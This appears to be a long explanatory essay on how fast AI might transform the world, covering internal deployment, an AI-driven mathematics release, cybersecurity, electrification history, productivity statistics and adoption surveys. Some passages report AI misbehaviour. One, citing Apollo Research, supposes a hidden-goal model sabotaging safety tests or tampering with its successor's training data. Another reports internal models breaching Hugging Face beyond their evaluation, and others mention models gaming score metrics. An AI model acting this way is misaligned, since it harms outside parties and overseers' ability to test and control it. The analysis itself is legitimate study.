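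Cindy Wu replied on X that most of the work lies in choosing the measure. Developers have to turn a vague idea of intelligence into a score, and AI will find ways to raise the score without becoming more intelligent. Patel answers that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. A study he commissioned of the data and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026 found that better data explained more of the progress in the first phase of training than better designs did. The data improved mostly because developers filtered it better and generated artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without expertise in any other field, so AI might learn to do it too.

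Anthropic's own tests give Patel some support. In one, each new model tries to make training code run faster, which a computer can easily check. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. But a computer can also check much of the code that runs finished models, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks involving that code. METR's finding that models could not design a useful AI evaluation is an even bigger problem for Patel, since researchers choose what to measure by designing evaluations.

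The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the time and computing power needed to check results. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, but a new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take weeks and thousands of chips. AI could still test most ideas on small models and save the large experiments for the best of them. How much this helps depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and the companies that know most about this have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

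## Can AI transform the world without spreading through the economy?

A company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The effect on people outside the company depends on how much it can do with systems that only it uses. If it can do a great deal, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect anyone. How much it can do differs between AI research, mathematics, software security, politics and physical production, because a developer needs different things from other people in each field.

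### Two meanings of "transformative"

People call AI transformative if it decides who holds power or if it greatly changes what an economy produces, and either can happen without the other. Suppose an AI developer accounts for 0.1% of a country's output and becomes ten times as productive within a year. National output rises by only 0.9%, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth. But if the developer has also learned to disable any computer network in the country, the balance of power has changed radically. On the other hand, AI that saves every office worker an hour a day would add a lot to output, but if everyone can buy it, nobody gains much power over anyone else.

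*AI 2027* is mainly about power. Its most important events concern who controls a handful of models, and they happen before robot factories appear. Narayanan and Kapoor write more about output, since they judge AI by how it changes industries and jobs. The forecast of years in *AI 2027* and their forecast of decades may therefore refer to different events.

### AI research and internal deployment

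AI research depends least on adoption by others, because the developer can use its own models. The developer still needs chips, electricity and money, but the people who supply them don't have to know what its best model can do. It can also sell an older model to the public to pay for its work with a stronger one.

The news site Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders are worried partly because they can do little to check how large the gap between internal and public models is.

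Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had set out the general case for concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper argued that many of the benefits and risks of advanced AI come from internal deployment, which hardly any rules seem to cover. Its main concerns were that a misaligned AI could help develop its own successors and that a company could gather enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

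Companies have good reason to test a model carefully before releasing it, but by then it may have spent months working on the company's own code, with more computing power than any customer would give it. If it had hidden goals, it could sabotage the tests or tamper with the data that trains the next model. A government limit on releases would not prevent this, because the model would already be in use inside the company.

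Two incidents at OpenAI in July 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests based on those failures and began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions.

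This partly supports internal deployment, since OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. But it was up to OpenAI to notice the problem and stop.

Gizmodo reports that in the other incident, a combination of OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested in an evaluation that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can affect people outside the company that developed it even before its release.

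### How an unreleased model changed mathematics

Mathematics is the best example of a developer changing a whole field by itself. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. Within 24 days, the model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of many more results, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in all.

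The model needed very little help to produce them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the computing cost of an average result at $100 to $1,000. That is consistent with the earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the tokens cost about $2,000 in total. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a company of its size.

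Leech and colleagues report that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or only 6% of the problems the model tried. But these were open research problems, and the solutions include 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

OpenAI needed other people much more once the proofs existed. At release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but someone who knows the subject still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This is harder for some results than for others. It is easy for a paper proving that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out, because the formal statement is nine lines long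 and uses a standard definition. For papers without a Lean proof, people have to check the argument itself. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and another 14 needed repairs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used.

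Understanding the proofs takes even longer. The zeta paper has 199 pages, and if the average manuscript had 60, the whole set would come to more than 43,000. Mathematicians normally expect authors to understand their papers, vouch for them and explain them in talks, but nobody may be able to do that for a proof that an AI wrote from one prompt. AGMAI, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, received over 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how companies should release such work. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to pay for the effort of understanding their results, but to let the mathematical community direct it. It also asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, warning that this could create a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

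The mathematics profession is already changing in response to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records advice from 32 mathematicians who met for two days that October. They urged departments to put students and early-career researchers first, and to change how they review research and hire because the relative value of different kinds of work is shifting quickly. They expected some of the changes to give faculty extra work for a while.

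Willison (2026) notes that a few months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had described a future of "big mathematics", in which people and machines collaborate on a large scale and people keep the creative parts. Tao expected this work to be decentralised, but in October one company did most of it with a model that nobody else could use.

So a field can change without general access to the AI that changes it. The proofs could spread much faster than the model because anyone can download a paper, and their validity doesn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting the model. But the manuscripts are weak evidence that a developer can change the wider world in this way. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta result. It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. By contrast, if a model found a quick way to break a widely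 used cipher, whoever had the method could immediately read other people's secrets.

### Software security

An attacker needs even less from other people than a mathematician does. The attacker needs a networked target with an unpatched flaw, and slow organisations have plenty of those.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

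Finding a flaw in software means noticing a mistake in the code, and exploiting it means building an attack that works. If AI mostly improves exploitation, flaws that are already publicly known become more dangerous. Suppose a software company publishes a fix, attackers need 40 days to build an attack on the flaw it reveals, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix. The hospital is at risk for 20 days. If AI lets the attackers finish in one day, the hospital is at risk for 59 days. Slow adoption of the fix therefore adds to the attackers' advantage.

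Defence does depend on diffusion. Anthropic could not repair other organisations' software, so Glasswing could work only if the chosen organisations used the model and got their customers to install the fixes. Organisations outside the programme had to wait, and they had little time to prepare before June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

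The example shows that a developer with an unreleased model could do a lot of damage quickly, but not that it could gain lasting power this way. Victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and retaliate, and a government that traced the attack could close the developer's data centres.

### Political influence

A company may not need many users to influence politics, but it does need people who will listen and officials who can act. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed a model to federal officials in Washington in the summer of 2026, before the public could use it. Such demonstrations can keep a government informed, but they also leave officials dependent on the company for what they know.

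Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become superhuman at politics. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. According to Second Thoughts, they reason that some events are so unpredictable that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong, and that trained people are already close to the limit.

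One answer is that AI could have a large effect even if it were no better than a good human campaigner, because a company could run a huge number of copies. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical AI that rewrites a candidate's speech during delivery in response to the audience's facial expressions. Lobbyists also seldom need to persuade people to act against their own interests. They look for officials who would gain from agreeing, and an AI could help find those officials and draft the bill. So a developer could have a lot of influence even if the prediction about persuasion is right. The evidence from 2026 on how far such influence could help someone seize power is thin.

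### What factories, laboratories and laws can hold back

The main reply is that a developer would need other people's resources and approval to transform the world. It may own data centres, but not most of the world's factories, mines or hospitals, and it can't approve its own drugs. An AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test its safety, build a plant and find the lithium.

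Narayanan and Kapoor support this reply by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to think, from power, the ability to make things happen. As Second Thoughts explains, people today are almost genetically identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over their surroundings. The extra power must have come from something other than better brains, such as tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge.

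The same history also gives some support to the other side, because societies with better ships and weapons conquered societies whose people were just as intelligent. A company whose research ran many times faster than everyone else's might build up a similar advantage in knowledge. But it would still have to turn that knowledge into equipment, and the reply is most convincing on this point.

| Channel | Could it decide who holds power? | Would it be visible in output? | What outside bottlenecks delay |
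|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yes, if the developer can turn its lead into military or political strength | Hardly at all at first | The supply of chips and electricity, but not the use of AI by researchers |
| Mathematics | Rarely, except where a result breaks something like a cipher | Slowly, through later inventions | Checking, understanding and application, but not discovery |
| Software security | Yes, at least for a time | Mostly as damage and repair costs | Defence much more than attack |
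| Political influence | Yes | Hardly | Formal decisions, but not lobbying |
| Experiments and physical production | Yes, for example through new weapons | Yes, more than any other channel | Almost everything |

The reply is therefore strong as a claim about economic output, because large gains from AI need factories, trials and many organisations that change how they work, and a developer can't supply all of that internally. It is much weaker as a claim about power, because three of the channels that could decide who holds power need few adopters or none.

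Even in the last row, a developer may not need thousands of adopters. A national government already has laboratories, an army and the authority to change the law, so one agreement with it could remove many obstacles that involve permission, though not those that involve time. A chip factory takes years to build even if a president orders it, and a new weapon that works in a simulation may fail on the test range.

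The distinction also affects what governments should watch. Adoption surveys and growth figures can show AI spreading through the economy, but they would give almost no warning of a change in power that began inside one company. Both teams in Asterisk want companies to report new capabilities and safety incidents quickly, even if AI never improves itself. OpenAI's October release only partly met such requests. The advisory group had asked for the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, but OpenAI supplied them for ten.

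## What earlier general-purpose technologies suggest about delay

AI's effect on economic output depends on how quickly organisations change around it, and people who expect that change to take decades usually cite the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard example in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Robert Solow had observed that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though companies had spent heavily on computers.

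David answered that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the paper, David noticed that both complaints came about 20 years after the main inventions, and that electricity did not benefit factories until the 1920s.

### From the central shaft to the rebuilt factory

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the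 engine's power.

Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

In the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. A department could then run while the rest of the plant was idle, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving on coal reduced total costs by less than 1%.

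Unit drive, which gave each machine a separate motor, made a much bigger difference. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since every motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But it let manufacturers remove the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from early enthusiasts, who may have exaggerated, but they would have to have exaggerated greatly for the true gain to be as small as the saving on fuel.

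| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machines | Typical use | Main source of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | Turning old shafts, with group drive in some new plants | Factories' own generators |
| 1909 | About 25% | Group drive | Factories' own generators (64%) |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading | Power companies (57%) |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive | Power companies |

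The shares are well documented, but nobody collected figures on unit drive. Devine infers its timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, compare this history with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. In American manufacturing, this productivity grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, even though the electric share rose by similar amounts in the two decades, about 28 and 25 percentage points. This is the best evidence in this history that how factories used motors mattered more than how many they had.

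Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Few wanted to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked, and many added motors to it without removing the old equipment. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors. Architects and engineers had to learn how to build the new factories, and they could learn only as fast as companies commissioned them.

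Electricity was only one cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. The summary of David's paper attributes only about half of the acceleration to electric motors, based on a comparison of industries. Anyone who uses the 1920s to predict a surge from AI has to explain what will have the same effect as high wages and heavy investment in new plants.

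### Steam and computers

Steam is a weaker precedent for this kind of delay. When manufacturers replaced water wheels with steam engines, they kept the shafts and belts, so they had much less to reorganise. Devine says they switched mainly because steam was cheaper or because they lacked water power where and when they needed it. Steam's wider effects still took a long time to reach workers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, cite "Engels' Pause", about half a century of the British Industrial Revolution in which industry advanced but wages stagnated.

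Computers followed the electrical pattern more closely. David and Wright report that computers and other office machines provided no more than 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, but 13.8% by 1990. Many companies used their new personal computers as terminals for old mainframes, much as factories had attached motors to old shafts. People produced more reports and better-looking documents, but this changed little about how they worked together.

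### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may exist only in the statistics. Economists usually estimate productivity growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting what extra capital and labour explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a company adopting a general-purpose technology also has to invest in new processes, staff skills and other assets that are mostly missing from official statistics. The workers and machines used to build these assets seem to produce nothing at the time. Later, the assets raise output but are not counted as an input. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, following a J-shaped curve.

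A hypothetical company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign its processes. From the third year, everyone makes goods again and the new processes add five units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning processes | Goods made | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
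| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

True productivity includes the redesign as output in years 1 and 2 and as capital in year 3. It stays constant in this example because the five extra units are the return on the earlier investment. A real technology could also raise true productivity, and the J-curve would then be in addition to that gain.

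For the growth rate of productivity, the error is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here *z* is the price of some recorded investment, such as a computer, and λ is its value once installed, including the unrecorded work that goes with it. *s* is the share of such investment in output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each dollar of computers needs two dollars of unrecorded work, so λ/z is 3, and that *s* is 2%. If investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured growth is 0.8 percentage points too low. If investment later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, measured growth is 0.4 points too high. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though companies are still doing unrecorded work.

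Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate companies' hidden capital by comparing their stock-market values with the assets on their books. After adjusting for this capital, mostly related to software and computers, they find that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening by about 0.3 percentage points a year, decades after offices began buying personal computers. The later phase, when official statistics overstate productivity growth, can therefore take decades to arrive.

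They found the effect of AI to be small but growing. For AI to explain the whole shortfall in American growth in 2017, every dollar of recorded AI investment would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment. They considered that plausible, since an earlier study had found that a dollar of computer capital could add almost $12 to a company's market value. But the method relies on share prices, so if investors are too optimistic about a technology, their optimism will look like hidden capital.

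The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. Low productivity in AI's early years could mean that companies are building valuable new processes or that they are wasting money. David and Wright gave a similar warning about computers, arguing that history could show it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

### Looking for the dip in factories that use AI

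*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct test so far, using Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 and performance data on tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive, even though their companies had chosen to adopt it. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

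To separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, they also looked at companies whose decision to adopt depended on whether their staff had AI skills. They estimated a loss of about 44% for these companies but do not think the figure applies to companies that were well prepared for AI, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the typical loss from adoption.

Growth came later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. AI-using companies of all ages also tended to add jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. But these results cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate the recovery a company could have expected when it adopted AI.

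This J-curve differs from the one in the invented example. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to real disruption rather than bad measurement. Unfinished goods piled up, and companies bought robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. If that pattern holds elsewhere, better statistics would not eliminate the early losses.

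### Whether adoption lags have shortened

Electrification took about 40 years, and average adoption lags across countries are close to that. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that 166 countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How do new technologies diffuse* (World Intellectual Property Organization) found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy technologies.

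Countries have adopted newer technologies much faster than older ones, a trend these averages obscure. Indonesia's adoption of steam and motor ships trailed Britain's by 131 years, while Vietnam trailed the United States in computers by only 11. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast of how long AI will take to reach a country, especially when users need only a web browser.

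Countries differ in how much they use a technology as well as in when they get it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separate the two using the curve of a technology's use over time. Getting the technology later moves a country's curve to the right, and using less of it moves the curve down. Across 25 technologies, they put the average delay at 42 years and the intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level. They conclude that differences in intensity matter most for explaining why countries' productivity diverged.

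The record therefore supports both sides of the debate about AI. The early spread of chatbots fits a long trend towards faster first use, but that trend is weak evidence of how soon companies will use AI deeply. These studies also do not show how long the leading economy takes to reorganise, because they compare whole countries, most of which were followers.

### Does AI fit the pattern?

Three technologies are a tiny sample, and most of the detailed evidence concerns one of them. A longer list would not help much. Some scholars also include lasers, the internet and the factory system, but David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

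Other countries provide more evidence. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, and in Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s. Once they started, both countries electrified faster than the United States because they could copy a system Americans had already worked out. Companies might copy a successful way of organising work around AI just as quickly.

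But these are more cases of the same technology. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared electricity use in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing. They found no general productivity boost, and that gains varied widely from country to country. History is thus better evidence that a new technology achieves little without reorganisation than that a productivity surge will follow after a set number of years.

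AI also has a head start because it runs on devices and networks that people already have, whereas factories had to wait for power stations and cheap electricity. This should remove part of the delay, but probably not the largest part. More than half of factory power was electric by 1919, but the big gains had not yet come.

Existing computers did not make AI easy to adopt in manufacturing either. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, although digital technology was already widespread. Managers most often blamed cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a shortage of expertise. However, these figures predate ChatGPT, and a chatbot is much easier to try than a system that inspects parts on an assembly line.

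The most serious objection, from Second Thoughts, is that a flexible enough AI could do some of the reorganising itself, which no electric motor could. In the invented company, if AI did half the redesign at negligible cost, only five workers would have to stop making goods, and measured productivity would fall to 0.95 instead of 0.90. But many more companies might reorganise at once if redesign were cheaper, so the dip in national statistics could still be large, though it should be shorter.

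Electrification is a partial test of what happens when someone else does the work of adoption. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Devine thinks that power companies like this one helped unit drive spread, but they had less success with manufacturers that already generated their own electricity, because even with free help those manufacturers did not want to write off equipment that still worked.

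David thought this problem could be worse with computers. A steam engine eventually wears out and its owner has to replace it, but a company's files and routines can last indefinitely, so nothing forces a redesign. AI could make the redesign cheaper without giving managers a reason to start. A new company has no old routines to give up, which may be one reason younger plants did better with AI.

The factory study cannot settle how much of the reorganising AI will do, because its data predate today's agents. A similar study of companies adopting agents now would be a good test. If agents can take over much of that work, the early losses should be smaller and shorter than those of 2017 and 2021, especially in older companies.

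## How fast generative AI is being adopted

In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series based on Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey, reports that AI assisted with 6.3% of work hours that quarter and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours.

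These three numbers don't conflict, because they measure different things: whether people use AI, how much of their work it touches, and whether they get more done. People who think AI is spreading at record speed tend to quote the first, while those who think it is spreading slowly prefer the other two.

### Counting users

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming survey about 5,000 people online each quarter and weight the answers to match official figures on the population and workforce. They explain what generative AI is, name a few products, and ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether people use it outside their job. In 2024, 29% of respondents used ChatGPT, close to the 27% that the Pew Research Center found by sampling postal addresses, which suggests that the online panel didn't attract far too many people who like technology.

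*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs three years after the launch of the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. To make the data comparable, the economists copied their question from a 1984 government survey of computer use. Overall use of generative AI also grew faster than internet use did after 1995.

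Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot is cheap or free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. They think it quite possible that, by a better measure, AI has spread much more slowly than the PC. Nobody can check this with the 1984 survey because it did not record how long people used their computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger objection to another popular comparison. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this mostly reflects curious people trying a free product, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Two months is also too short for people to have reorganised their work.

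Surveys of companies give lower figures. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. With the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 it was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

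Two other surveys are widely quoted. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, in web surveys of about 23,000 people. The consultancy McKinsey asks people in companies around the world about their organisations. McKinsey's 2025 survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, according to Silicon Canals, and its latest results are in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Latest figure |
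|---|---|---|
| FRED Blog, from the economists' survey | Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | 39% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI in their role at least a few times a year | 53% (August 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees who use it daily | 16% (August 2026) |
| Fortune, from the Census Bureau's survey | Businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25% (reported in December 2026) |
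| McKinsey | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function | Almost 90% (2026) |
| McKinsey | Organisations that report any effect on operating profit | 37% (2026) |

Company size explains part of the difference between adoption estimates. A survey of businesses counts a café with three employees as much as a bank with 100,000, and large companies use AI more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census survey, the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

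Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% with a survey of executives from the same period, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations for such gaps are that surveys ask different questions and differ in how much use counts as adoption, that some respondents don't know what their colleagues do, and that some may want to look modern.

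European figures vary for the same reasons. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that 12% of workers in 35 countries used generative AI at work in 2024. In a telephone survey from about the same time, 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in a year. The telephone survey covered more kinds of AI and a longer period, so its higher figure is weak evidence of faster adoption.

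### From users to hours of work

Narayanan and Kapoor's case that adoption is shallow relies on a calculation from the first version of the economists' paper. In that calculation, 40% of adults use generative AI, but it is used in 0.5–3.5% of work hours, for a gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

The calculation does not use the 40% figure, because that figure includes people without jobs and people who use AI only at home. The hours come from workers' reports of how often and how long they used AI in the previous week. Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on several of those days, but not all, for 15 to 60 minutes each time. That person used AI for at least 15 minutes on two days, or 1.3% of their working hours, and at most an hour on four days, or 10%. Averaging the lower and upper bounds separately across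 all workers, with non-users at zero, gives a range for the whole workforce.

The last step assumes that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it. VentureBeat reports that this was the median gain in five randomised studies. Taking 25% of 0.5% and of 3.5% gives an estimate of 0.125% to 0.875%, which the economists called "highly speculative", according to CFO Dive.

Newer data give higher estimates. Assisted hours are now 6.3% of all work hours in the survey, and a quarter of that is 1.6%. Since late 2024, the economists have also asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, which makes the 25% assumption unnecessary. The answers came to 1.4% of all work hours at first and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

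To convert saved hours into output, the economists gave more weight to people with higher wages, who use AI more. This raised the 2024 figure for hours saved from 1.4% to 1.9%. They then multiplied by 0.57, labour's share of production costs in the work that AI affects, and got 1.1%. If both ratios still hold, today's saving of 2.2% of hours implies a potential output gain of about 1.7%.

| | First estimate (2024) | Late 2024, later estimate | Second quarter of 2026 |
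|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted | 0.5–3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Gain if AI adds 25% in those hours | 0.125–0.875% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | Not asked | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Potential gain in output from the saved hours | Not estimated | 1.1% | About 1.7% |

The point estimates for assisted hours look more precise than they are. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives a range of 1–7% for late 2024.

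These gains are also totals since ChatGPT appeared, not annual growth rates. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the potential gain rose by about 0.6 percentage points, or 0.4 a year. That would be noticeable in an economy where labour productivity usually grows by around 2% a year, but only if people use the saved time to produce more. Workers who finish a task early may instead take a longer break without telling their employer.

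Workers may also misjudge how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when AI slowed them down. But the survey could also miss large savings, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours a week. A programmer whose agents do 20 hours of work falls into the same bracket as someone who saves five. The 2024 question about hours of use covered time spent "actively using" AI, and an agent that works overnight adds very little to that time. The averages therefore describe ordinary office use better than they describe the heaviest users, who matter most to the pace-first view.

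### Widespread but shallow

Since August 2025, the economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues have also shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they do and which they do with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls the result "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But adoption exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six, and it doesn't exceed 70% for any single task.

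What AI could do in a job doesn't reliably predict what people use it for. Researchers often rate occupations by "exposure", the share of tasks AI should be able to help with, and these ratings explain 5% to 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the findings, gives medical secretaries as an example. One rating predicts that 61% of them use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Special education teachers use it about twice as much as the ratings predict.

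Some workers are keen users of AI while others in the same job never use it. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Experience explains more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

Google finds a similar pattern in conversations with its own AI. People use it in 68% of occupations, but for only 21% of tasks in the median occupation where they use it at all. Conversation logs are also limited because the developer usually doesn't know the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall into a category for editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task.

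Daily use of AI at work is growing proportionally faster than total use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 45% of employees in Gallup's August 2025 survey used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. A year later, total use had risen by less than a fifth, to 53%, and daily use by more than half, to 16%.

### Wages, hours and output

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of workers in eleven occupations with official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than about 1%.

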